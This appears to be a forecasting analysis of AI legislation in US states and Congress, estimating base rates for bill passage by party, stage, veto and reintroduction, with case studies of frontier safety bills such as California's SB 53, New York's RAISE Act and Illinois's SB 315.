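Republicans were the lead sponsors of 24.8% of the bills FPF tracked in 2025 but 40.5% of those that passed both chambers. A Republican's bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's. Governors' decisions widened the gap slightly, because all three bills that California Governor Newsom vetoed had Democratic sponsors.

Subject matter explains some of the gap between the parties' passage rates. Gluck and colleagues classed 43.4% of Republican bills and 26.5% of Democratic bills as government oversight and strategy, a category that includes task forces and investment programs. Such bills pass more easily than bills that impose duties on companies. But if each type of bill had passed at the same rate for both parties, Republican bills would have been only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as Democratic bills.

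The gap also persists when the oversight bills are excluded, which leaves roughly 29 Republican bills and 116 Democratic ones. FPF lists 20 industry-related bills that passed both chambers, of which six had Republican sponsors, 13 had Democratic sponsors and one was part of New York's budget. So about 21% of the Republican bills and 11% of the Democratic ones passed both chambers.

Control of the legislature is a more promising explanation. All 19 of those sponsors belonged to the party that held the majority in their state's legislature. Republican successes came from Arkansas, Montana, Texas and Utah, and Democratic ones from California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Nevada and New York. Democrats may have filed more bills in states where they could not pass them, or in New York, where most AI bills die regardless of party. FPF's figures don't separate majority from minority sponsors, so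 they aren't enough to test this properly.

Several of the Republican laws also imposed lighter requirements. Montana's law created a "right to compute" that limits government restrictions on AI, and it required a risk policy for critical infrastructure. One of Utah's laws gave makers of mental health chatbots a legal defense if they documented their safeguards.

For these reasons, a forecaster should ask whether the sponsor is in the majority before giving any weight to the party label. The 2025 advantage also may not have lasted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (March 2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI legislation while the White House pressed for a national standard. In Florida, proposals backed by Governor Ron DeSantis struggled in the House, whose Republican speaker preferred to leave the matter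 to federal regulators. But Republican-led states later passed chatbot laws, so the resistance depended on the subject.

### The frontier safety bills

State legislators filed at least 16 frontier safety proposals in 11 states from 2024 to 2026. Three became law with their main duties intact, in California, New York and Illinois, and Connecticut enacted one provision. The list below starts with the bills that IAPP's March 2026 tracker marks as having provisions for foundation or frontier models. It adds Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and omits a New York consumer protection bill that was mainly about discrimination. Companion bills share a row.

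| State | Proposal | Outcome | What it contained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Shutdown capability, audits, duties on computing providers |
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Law | Lost mandatory audits |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | Law, amended in 2026 | Lost outside evaluation and whistleblower protection |
| Illinois | HB 3506 (2025) | Not enacted | Covered cheaper models made by big spenders |
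| Illinois | SB 3261 / HB 4705 (2026) | Not enacted | Audits and a child-protection plan |
| Illinois | SB 3312 (2026) | Not enacted | Would have kept incident reports out of public records requests |
| Illinois | HB 4799 (2026) | Not enacted | Same records exemption as SB 3312 |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | Law | Kept mandatory audits, starting in 2028 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 (2026) | Law | Only whistleblower protection for frontier developers' staff |
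| Michigan | HB 4668 (2025) | Not close to passage in mid-2026 | Audits |
| Massachusetts | S 2630 (2025–26) | Not enacted | Near copy of California's law |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 (2026) | Not enacted | Transparency and a child-protection plan |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 (2026) | Not enacted | Transparency and a child-protection plan |
| Utah | HB 286 (2026) | Not enacted | Transparency, child protection, whistleblower protection |
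| Virginia | HB 713 / SB 365 (2026) | Not enacted | One type of duty on frontier developers |
| Vermont | HB 341 (2025–26) | Not enacted | Frontier duties combined with rules on automated decisions |

The list is a minimum because IAPP's tracker is a snapshot, which misses bills that had already died and bills filed later. It probably misses few from 2025, because FPF's separate count for that year implies only six or seven frontier or foundation-model bills. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* likewise describes AI safety legislation as "only a handful of bills each session".

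The outcomes for the unsuccessful states come mainly from two later surveys. Brennen wrote in July that only Illinois was about to join California and New York, although Massachusetts was still considering a proposal. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named the same three states in late October. Michigan's bill can still pass in theory, but it will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this month.

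California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, are similar to these bills but are not on the list because they mainly set rules for auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 changed a good deal before it passed. In the 2025 version, private organizations would have written safety standards and certified the developers that met them. A later version, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have had a new state commission write the standards.

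### How the successful bills changed

SB 1047 would have required much more than any frontier bill that has since become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared it with its successors. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as some cheaper modified versions. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

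Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, he warned, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." The next bill, SB 53, imposed lighter duties but still focused on the largest developers, keeping the computing threshold and adding a revenue test. A forecaster who took Newsom's objection literally would have wrongly expected SB 53 to cover smaller models.

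Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53, the RAISE Act and Michigan's bill and found that sponsors in several states moved from liability toward transparency after the veto. SB 53 then lost more provisions in the legislature. The final text drops audits and instead requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An earlier draft would also have required the Attorney General to report to lawmakers if smaller developers came to pose substantial catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

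But one change broadened SB 53. The bill at first defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, and the final version lowered the number to 50.

New York's RAISE Act originally included outside evaluations and whistleblower protection, but lost both. The original bill also covered *distilled* models, which developers train cheaply on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to CSIS, legislators probably added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a capable low-cost Chinese model released in January 2025. The final law doesn't mention distillation and uses California's revenue threshold.

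The 2026 amendments brought the act close to California's law. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that they matched the terms Hochul's office had set when she signed it. They also strengthened the act in places, adding loss of control over a model to the risks it covers and lowering the death threshold to 50. Counting the amendments as a second successful bill would inflate the pass rate, because they settled the terms of a law that already existed.

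The Illinois bill that passed, SB 315, was not on IAPP's March list. Its low number dates from early 2025, which suggests that legislators put the safety text into an older bill late in the session. They passed it overwhelmingly, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A forecaster tracking only the four earlier Illinois proposals would have seen all of them fail.

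SB 315 kept the audit duty that California and New York had dropped. MultiState attributes the bill's success partly to OpenAI, which changed its position and endorsed the emerging state model as the basis for a national standard. The audit duty begins in 2028, a year after most of the law, which gives auditors time to prepare.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Kept | Kept | Kept |
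| Report serious incidents | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Pay for independent audits | Removed | Removed | Kept |

The safety framework requirement survived in all three states, and the audit requirement in one. The shutdown requirement has not returned in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Three laws are too few for reliable rates, but they give forecasters a rough ranking. Publication requirements are the most likely to survive, audits are doubtful, and a power to force shutdowns is unlikely to survive.

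Connecticut's SB 5 kept little of a larger agenda. According to LexBlog, the state Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House did not take them up because the governor threatened a veto. The 2026 version covered several narrower subjects instead. Engine correctly says that SB 5 "regulates frontier model developers", but the phrase is easy to misread. Brennen found that the act protects those developers' employees when they report dangers but requires no risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

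### Why the other frontier bills failed

CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed and more moderate ones became law. SB 1047 fits that pattern, and so does Michigan's bill, which resembles the original RAISE Act. Massachusetts and Illinois fit it poorly. Massachusetts considered a near copy of the law California had already adopted but did not pass it, and Illinois passed the only one of the three laws that requires audits. A less demanding bill avoids some opposition but still needs sponsors influential enough to get it a vote.

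Party control better separates the states that passed frontier legislation from those that didn't. Six of the 11 states were under full Democratic control when they considered these bills: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. Three of the six passed a full frontier law, and Connecticut passed its single provision. The other five states passed none of their bills, so the Republican advantage in FPF's general data is no reason to expect Republican frontier bills to do well.

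The clearest test is Utah's HB 286, which had a Republican sponsor in a Republican legislature. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) describes transparency and whistleblower duties like those California had passed. The White House opposed the bill, and it failed. Nebraska's frontier bill also failed, in a session that produced a chatbot law. Illinois instead passed its frontier bill, SB 315, while a companion chatbot bill, SB 3262, died.

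### Three ways to count the frontier record

| Unit | Full frontier laws | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, 2024–2026 | 3 | 16 | 19% |
| States, 2024–2026 | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| First proposals in each state | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| New proposals after an earlier one failed or stalled | 2 states | 2 states | Too few to use |

Counting Connecticut as a success would raise the proposal rate to 25% and the state rate to 36%. The state rate is higher mainly because Illinois contributed five proposals and one law. Forecasting whether Illinois would regulate frontier developers required the state rate, while forecasting the outcome of SB 3312 required the proposal rate.

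Only New York passed a full frontier law from its first proposal. California passed SB 53 the year after SB 1047 was vetoed, and Illinois succeeded in 2026 after HB 3506 stalled in 2025. These cases are a reason not to treat one failure as final, but they don't show that a second attempt usually works, because sponsors tend to try again where they already have support, as Wiener did in California.

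The difference between the 19% for proposals and the 8% for company-binding bills in general could be chance. Sixteen bills with an 8% chance each would produce three or more laws about 13% of the time. The rate is also lower in the most recent year, 2026, when legislatures had 13 of these proposals before them and only SB 315 became a full frontier law, or 8%. Counted by state, the 2026 rate is one in nine.

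For a new frontier bill in 2027, 8% is therefore a better starting rate than 19%. The estimate should be higher in a state under full Democratic control, particularly if a large developer supports the bill, and lower in a Republican state while the White House opposes such laws. The starting rate for a state passing any frontier law, rather than a particular bill, is higher, at about 11% in the minority of states where legislators have filed at least one proposal.

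## Updating as a state bill advances, stalls or reaches the governor

A state bill that would put a duty on AI companies starts with about an 8% chance of becoming law. The chance rises to roughly 40% once one chamber has passed the bill and to about 80% once it reaches the governor. The 80% figure comes from a count of 2025 bills, but the 40% is an estimate that could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

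### How far each stage moves the forecast

A bill has to clear every stage to become law, so updating after any one of them takes a single division:

P(law | cleared the stage) = P(law) ÷ P(clearing the stage)

Eidelman and colleagues found that 36% of a million state bills reached the floor. The study's totals suggest that about 18% became law. If so, a bill that reached the floor had a 50% chance (18 ÷ 36) of becoming law, nearly three times the 18% chance for all bills.

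Reaching the floor multiplies a bill's chances by only 1.3 in Colorado and Arkansas, where most bills get that far, but by more than six in New Jersey and Massachusetts, where few do. A forecast should therefore rise much more when a bill reaches the floor in Massachusetts than in Colorado.

California has the best stage-by-stage counts for AI bills. Its legislature considered 48 in 2025, of which 12 reached Governor Newsom and nine became law, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* counted 17 still pending a few weeks before the session ended. An AI bill's chance of becoming law that year therefore rose from 19% at the start (9 of 48) to 53% in the last weeks (9 of 17) and 75% once it reached the governor (9 of 12).

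The 19% rate is well above the roughly 7% that NCSL's older lists imply for California. Those lists include eight approvals in six years, but MultiState counts 18 laws in 2024 alone, so 19% is a better starting estimate for California AI bills in general.

Nobody has published the share of company-binding AI bills that pass one chamber nationwide, but two calculations give a range for their chance of enactment after that point. If these bills reach the floor as often as other bills, the chance is 8 ÷ 36, or 22%. The other calculation uses Gluck and colleagues' list of 2025 bills on particular uses of AI. Of the fifteen that passed at least one chamber, ten passed both and eight (53%) became law. That figure is probably too high, because the list includes only "key" bills among those that stopped after one chamber. A forecast of 40% is between the two.

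The outcomes of those 15 bills also differed by breadth. Five would have regulated AI across many kinds of important decisions, and none of them became law that year. Eight of the ten narrower bills did. Five cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero for the next broad bill that passes a chamber. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 7, or 14%.

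### Forecasting from the day of filing

Eidelman and colleagues tested how well a computer model could predict which bills would reach the floor using only what was known at or shortly after filing. They collected bills, sponsors, committee assignments and recorded actions from the websites of all 50 state legislatures and the District of Columbia's council, covering an average of ten sessions per state. They counted a bill as reaching the floor if it passed its first chamber or received a recorded floor vote. A bill that a committee approved but the chamber never considered counted as a failure.

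The researchers gave the models four kinds of information:

- the sponsors, including their number, their parties, whether they belonged to the majority, and a score from 0 to 10 for how far their bills tended to get
- the committee, including how often it sent bills onward and whether the sponsors sat on it
- the bill's chamber, filing date and any companion bill
- the words in the state's official title and description, which averaged only 17 and 18 words

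Each chamber had its own four models because procedures and politics differ so much between chambers. Three made separate predictions: a regression that adds up weighted features, a text classifier, and a collection of decision trees. The fourth combined their predictions, for a total of 400 models across 100 chambers.

| Information used | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: always guess the chamber's more common outcome | 68% | 0.60 |
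| Title and description | 73% | 0.53 |
| Sponsors | 76% | 0.48 |
| Committee and bill details | 81% | 0.39 |
| Sponsors, committee and bill details | 85% | 0.32 |
| All of the above, with the text | 86% | 0.31 |
| All of the above, plus later events | 94% | 0.16 |

Log-loss matters more than accuracy to someone who has to state a probability, because it penalizes confident mistakes, with lower scores being better. A log-loss of 0.60 means that the geometric average of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes was about 55%. That average was about 73% for the full model at filing and about 85% for the model with later events.

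The bill's subject, as far as a title conveys it, told the models less than the committee did. Adding the text to everything else improved accuracy by barely one percentage point. A forecaster with ten minutes to spend on a new bill should therefore find out which committee has it and whether a sponsor sits there before studying its wording. (The wording still determines whether the bill contains a binding duty.)

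The same fact can matter in one state and hardly at all in another. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority was the most important sponsor feature in Wisconsin, which has strong parties, and among the least important in Texas. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked in the top five in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi but below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania.

The study is a limited guide to AI bills because it dates from 2018, before most of them were introduced, and covers bills on every subject. It predicts floor action, which fewer than half of bills reach, and doesn't cover the second chamber or the governor. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the bills. This method normally mixes bills from different years, so accuracy on a future session could be lower. The 94% figure also overstates how well the model forecasts, because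 the later events it uses include votes and readings right up to floor action. Newer research on AI bills mostly counts and compares them and doesn't offer a forecasting model of this scope.

### Deadlines and the end of the session

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identified 43 legislative documents on labeling or tracing AI-generated content, using trackers and official sources covering January 2022 to January 2025. Seven became law. Most of the other 36 died because a legislative session ended, which automatically rejects everything still pending.

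The overall rate of 16% (7 of 43) combines state, federal and EU legislation. Six of the 32 state bills (19%) became law, as did the single EU text, the AI Act, but none of the ten federal bills did. Seven of the state bills came from New York, and all seven failed. The sample also came from keyword searches, so 19% is only a rough estimate for state AI bills.

Of the 26 state bills in the paper that did not become law, a governor vetoed only one, Louisiana's S 97, citing free speech and the need for more study. The rest never got through the legislature. Most failed bills are never voted down, so a forecaster who waits for a "no" vote before lowering an estimate will usually be too late.

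Many legislatures set earlier deadlines too. A committee deadline is the last day for a committee to approve a bill, and a *crossover deadline* is the last day for a bill to pass its first chamber and move to the second. Missing either usually kills the bill for that year. But the proposal can survive if legislators move its text into a bill that is still alive, as they seem to have done with Illinois's SB 315.

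An approaching deadline should lower the forecast even when nothing happens. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing its first chamber within ten weeks, and successful bills pass at an even pace over that time. After five weeks without a vote, half of the successful outcomes have been ruled out:

P(passes the chamber) = 0.10 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) = 11%

A bill that has not passed its first chamber after nine weeks has a 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%, chance of still doing so. If passing one chamber gives a bill a 40% chance of becoming law, the overall forecast for this bill falls from 8% at the start to about 4%, and then to about 1% after nine weeks.

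Legislatures do much of their work at the end of the session, so a lack of early progress is weaker evidence that a bill will fail than this calculation implies. California's legislature passed about 1,200 bills in 2024, nearly 1,000 of them in the final days, according to CalMatters. A California bill that hasn't had its final vote by July is on a normal schedule.

Whether a pending bill carries over to the next year depends on the state's rules. By MultiState's count, 21 of 44 states did not let bills carry over from 2025 to 2026, so sponsors there had to file again. In the four states whose legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, a bill that failed in 2025 has to wait until 2027.

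A bill that appears to have failed can carry over and become law the following year. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, noted that California legislators had held several AI and privacy bills until 2026. At least four bills filed in 2025 became law in 2026: SB 503 on bias in medical software, SB 813 and AB 1405 on auditing, and AB 1331 on workplace surveillance. If all four were among MultiState's 48, then at least 11% of the 36 bills that had not reached the governor in 2025 became law a year later. The two-year pass rate for the 48 would be at least 27%, up from 19% after the first year.

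Few bills will carry over into 2027, because most states' two-year sessions end in 2026. New Jersey and Virginia are the exceptions, because their sessions began in 2026. Almost everywhere else, a sponsor will have to start again with a new bill.

### The governor's decision

Governor Newsom vetoed a quarter of the AI bills he received in 2025, a higher share than in 2024 or 2026, based on the available counts.

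| Year | AI bills sent to Newsom | Signed | Vetoed | AI veto rate | Veto rate for all bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 19 | 18 | At least 1 | At least 5% | Nearly 16% |
| 2025 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 25% | 13% |
| 2026 | More than 20 | No total | At least 2 | Just under 10% or less, if there were only two | No total |

The 2024 figures come from MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, which mentions only the SB 1047 veto. The 13% veto rate for all bills in 2025 comes from CALO News, which reported 794 signatures and 123 vetoes.

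*California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) reported that more than 20 AI bills went to Governor Newsom in 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported the two vetoes, both of bills that would have protected health care workers. Newsom may have vetoed others, although Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) found that he had signed every AI, privacy and advertising bill it tracked except one on personal data. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) puts the year's total at 1,160 bills on all subjects.

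Wider definitions change the 2025 veto rate somewhat. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The California Legislature’s Push for More Privacy and AI Regulations* (2026) counted five vetoes among 16 privacy and AI bills, or 31%.

For a bill that binds companies, national figures give a better starting point. FPF's list for 2025 has 20 industry-related bills that passed both chambers. Adding Virginia's HB 2094, which the governor had already vetoed, makes 21. Governors signed 17 (81%) and vetoed four. Newsom vetoed three of the eight bills that reached him, while other governors vetoed one of 13. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a forecaster should not apply his record to a bill that reaches his successor.

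HB 2094 was one of the broad bills on AI in important decisions. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems' effects and run a risk management program. It would also have given people a right to an explanation and an appeal when a decision went against them. The bill had a Democratic sponsor and passed both chambers, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. A forecaster should lower the 81% when the governor and the legislature's majority belong to different parties, particularly for a broad bill.

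Party alone doesn't determine whether a governor signs a bill. California's governor, Newsom, is a Democrat and vetoed bills from a Democratic legislature. New York's Democratic governor signed a ban on rent-setting algorithms that use competitors' data in the same year that Colorado's Democratic governor vetoed a similar measure.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing two AI bills in 2025 suggest checking whether a milder bill is also awaiting signature or an agency is already working on the problem, since either gives a governor an easy alternative to signing. Newsom objected that AB 1064 could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors, and he signed a lighter bill, SB 243, that he said would provide the needed protection. SB 7 would have made employers tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions. He called it too broad and pointed to new rules from the state's privacy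 agency.

Political pressure can also push a governor toward signing. In 2026, labor leaders backed nine AI bills and said that Newsom's decisions on them would affect their support for any presidential run. Johnson reported that he signed seven of the nine, after vetoing several union-backed AI bills the year before.

Veto rates understate governors' influence, because legislators often drop or rewrite bills they expect the governor to veto, as happened with Connecticut's broad AI bills. Forecasters should lower a bill's probability as soon as the governor threatens a veto, even if the bill is still in committee.

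A governor's silence near the deadline is a weaker signal. Newsom had 30 days to act on bills that passed at the end of the 2026 session, and any he neither signed nor vetoed would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. He signed SB 1119, a chatbot bill, on September 10 but did not sign SB 947, on AI in firing and discipline, until the last day.

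### When a failed bill comes back

A bill reintroduced after a veto is more likely to become law than one reintroduced after dying in committee. Both chambers have already passed a version of the vetoed bill, and the governor has usually explained the objections to it.

SB 947 began as a revision of SB 7. It still requires employers to notify workers, but only when they rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. This narrower requirement partly addresses Newsom's complaint about breadth, but the California Chamber of Commerce still called the bill's definitions overly broad.

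The other two AI bills Newsom vetoed in 2025 also had partial successors. SB 1119 put new duties on chatbots that children use, though it did not revive AB 1064's near-ban. SB 11 would have required a warning on tools that create digital replicas of people and clarified that impersonation laws cover such replicas. The warning did not return, but SB 1111, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes it, has a counterpart to the impersonation provision. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists changes to likeness and impersonation law among the measures Newsom signed. SB 53 had similarly followed the vetoed SB 1047, and Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025* (2025) calls it a "mulligan", or second try.

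Each of these four vetoes led within about a year to a law on the same subject that left out something important. But all four cases come from one governor and one legislature, and the record elsewhere is worse. Connecticut's broad bill failed a second time, and New York's S 1169 passed the Senate in two successive years without becoming law by mid-2026. Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 did not lead to a broad discrimination law in Virginia the next year, although Democrats had by then taken full control of the state government.

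The forecast for a bill revised to address a veto message could reasonably start at about 40%, the same as for a bill that has passed one chamber. This estimate is a judgment based on a handful of cases and assumes that the governor and the majority haven't changed. The forecast for a bill that returns unchanged after dying in committee should start near the ordinary rate, with a small increase if its sponsor has gained a seat on the committee or a majority.

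### A worked example

A hypothetical bill filed in January 2027 would require lenders to tell applicants when software has rejected them. The state has an average record, the sponsor belongs to the majority party, and the governor hasn't commented.

| Latest event | Chance of becoming law | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 8% | Estimated from MultiState's count of laws and FPF's share of bills that bind companies |
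| Passed one chamber | 40% | Estimated, within a range of 22% to 53% |
| Reached the governor | 81% | Measured: 17 of 21 bills in 2025 |

These figures imply the chance of clearing each stage. The bill has an 8 ÷ 40, or 20%, chance of passing its first chamber. If it does, it has a 40 ÷ 81, or 49%, chance of passing the second. Multiplying the chances for all three stages, 0.20 × 0.49 × 0.81, gives the original 8%.

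Neither chamber's figure is measured, and the second chamber's depends heavily on the 40% estimate. If that estimate were 22%, the second chamber would pass 27% of the bills it received, and if it were 53%, the chamber would pass 65%. Counting the AI bills that passed one chamber in a full year, including obscure ones, would improve this forecast more than another year of veto data.

Suppose the first chamber passes the bill in April by a wide margin. The forecast goes to 40%, and the margin should add only a little. Utah's chatbot bill, for example, failed after a near-unanimous House vote. If a committee in the second chamber then amends the bill to satisfy the banks, its chance of enactment rises, but the forecaster has to check whether the bill still includes the duty to notify applicants.

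If the second chamber adjourns without voting in a state that kills unfinished bills, this bill's chance drops to zero, and a new version in 2028 needs its own forecast. In a state that carries unfinished bills over, California's record suggests a chance of at least 11%. This bill's chance should be somewhat higher, perhaps 20%, because it has already passed a chamber.

If the second chamber passes the bill in June, the forecast rises to 81%. A governor from the other party, a public objection or a milder bill also awaiting the governor's decision would each justify a lower forecast. There is too little data to set a separate rate for any of them.

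## AI bills in the US Congress

An AI bill filed in Congress has about a 2% chance of becoming law under its own number, compared with about 12% in the states. For a bill that would put a duty on AI companies, 1% is a better starting estimate. Congress also enacts the text of many bills as part of larger ones, so a proposal's chance of becoming law in either form is perhaps two or three times as high.

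### The rate for all federal bills

A bill can pass at any time until the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so the pass rate for a whole Congress is more useful than the rate for a calendar year.

| Period | Introduced | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107th to 113th Congresses, 2001–2015 | 68,863 bills | 2,513 | 3.6% |
| 118th Congress, 2023–2025 | 19,316 measures | 274 | 1.4% |
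| 119th Congress, to August 31, 2026 | About 17,900 measures | 101 to 106 | 0.6% so far |

The first row comes from *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016), which leaves out resolutions. The other two rows include them, so their rates are slightly too low. Bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, made up 86% of measures introduced in the first eight months of 2026. If the share was the same in the 118th Congress, its rate for these two kinds alone was about 1.7%.

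The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws, the fewest in modern times, according to the congressional information service Legis1. The 119th enacted 101 in its first 534 days. Congresses since 2003 have typically almost doubled their total after that point. If the 119th does the same, it will finish with about 200 laws and an enactment rate near 1%.

Some published success rates are much higher because they count measures that were never meant to become law. In a review of the 118th Congress for the bill-tracking firm BillTrack50, Rogers (2025) counted 636 bills as passed, or 3.3%, but only 274 became law. A second review, Rogers (2025), counted 274 "successful" bills for 2025 alone (the matching number is a coincidence) and noted that a large share were ceremonial, such as commendations. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists only 72 public laws for the 2025 session.

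Most measures counted as "passed" in Congress's official statistics have not become law. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) reports 649 measures passed from January through August 2026, but only 34 public laws. Of the 649, 215 were simple resolutions, which only one chamber adopts, and 20 were concurrent resolutions, which both chambers adopt but the president doesn't sign. Most of the rest had passed only one chamber. A year earlier, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) showed 581 measures passed and 32 laws. In both years, there was roughly one law for every 19 measures counted as passed.

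The same statistics roughly show how much a forecast should rise when one chamber passes a bill. In those eight months of 2026, the House passed 291 of its own bills, and the Senate passed 20 House bills, or 7% as many. The Senate passed 77 of its own bills, and the House passed 21 Senate bills, or 27% as many. These percentages only approximate success rates, because some bills passed their first chamber in 2025 and others may still pass the second before the term ends. Allowing for that, a reasonable forecast is 10% to 15% for a bill that has passed only the House and 30% to 40% for one that has passed only the Senate. The forecast is lower after House passage partly because most contested bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

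### The rate for AI bills

Stanford HAI's 2025 index counted 221 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2024 and four that passed, a rate of 1.8%, which is close to the 118th Congress's rate for all bills. With only four bills passed, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 4.6%, so there is no sign that AI bills pass more or less often than others.

There is no equivalent figure for 2025 or 2026. Stanford HAI changed its method for the 2026 index and now counts only enacted laws. It found 25 federal laws from 2016 to 2025, but this total can't be divided by the old count of bills because the two come from different datasets. Members have kept filing bills, and Bullis (2026) reported dozens to regulate the industry or help it grow in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

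None of the bills that would constrain frontier developers was close to passing in the fall of 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Even bipartisan bills lacked it, including one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models.

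The 1% estimate for bills that bind companies is based on a ratio from the states, where such bills pass about two-thirds as often as AI bills in general (8% against 12%). Two-thirds of 1.8% is 1.2%. Rounding down is sensible because Congress has yet to pass a broad law binding AI developers and may be harder on these bills than the states are.

### Counting provisions as well as bills

Congress passes a few very large bills each year. Members attach many smaller proposals to them because leaders will make time for the large bills and a president is unlikely to veto them. One of these bills is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and has passed every year for decades. Others fund the government.

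The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025* (2025), republished from GovTrack, shows that counting only bills signed under their own numbers misses most enacted bills. President Trump had signed 61 bills that year, but GovTrack counted 196 as enacted when it included those folded into other bills. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 alone incorporated 40. Of the 11,815 measures introduced in 2025, 0.5% were signed under their own numbers and 1.7% were enacted by any route.

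Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) gives an example close to AI. The National Defense Authorization Act included language from H.R. 4860, a bill to support joint development of emerging technologies with Taiwan, but a tracker that follows only H.R. 4860 would count the bill as failed.

The reverse mistake is to count a bill as enacted when Congress kept its number but replaced its contents. Nay points to H.R. 3590, a short bill on housing taxes for service members that became the 906-page Affordable Care Act, and to H.R. 34, a tsunami warning bill that became the 21st Century Cures Act. The sponsors of the original text would not have considered either signing the success they had planned.

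To count provisions, a forecaster should start from the duty and not from the bill number. The work goes as follows:

1. Group the bills that contain the same proposal, including companion bills, and count each group once.
2. Search the final text of that Congress's defense, spending and other large laws for the proposal's distinctive definitions and section titles.
3. Record whether Congress enacted the proposal alone, inside another law, in part or not at all.
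4. Check whom the enacted text binds.

The same set of AI bills can have several correct success rates, depending on what is counted. As an invented example, suppose members file 50 AI bills that contain 40 distinct proposals. Congress enacts one proposal as a standalone bill, which binds companies, and three as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, of which one binds companies and two bind only the Pentagon. The success rate is 2% for bills (1 in 50), 10% for proposals enacted by any route (4 in 40), and 5% for proposals that are enacted and bind companies (2 in 40).

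The fourth step matters a great deal for AI. The NDAA mostly governs the armed forces, so an AI section in it is more likely to set rules for how the Defense Department buys or tests a system than for what a developer must publish. GovTrack's full multiplier of 3.2 is therefore too high for a bill that would bind companies. Some of the four AI laws from 2024 may also be large acts with an AI section, in which case multiplying would count them twice. A fair estimate is that 2% to 3% of proposals that would bind companies become law by any route.

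### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress imposed one AI-related duty on companies in 2025, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Platforms had a year to prepare for this requirement, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

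The act's subject helped it pass. Deepfakes harm identifiable people, whom members of both parties wanted to protect, and nearly half of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 also concern deepfakes. The act imposes duties on people who post the images and on platforms that host them. It did not require developers to test, change or withhold models, so it avoided the objection that other bills have faced, that they would slow American AI.

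It also had unusually strong backing. Its lead sponsors were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

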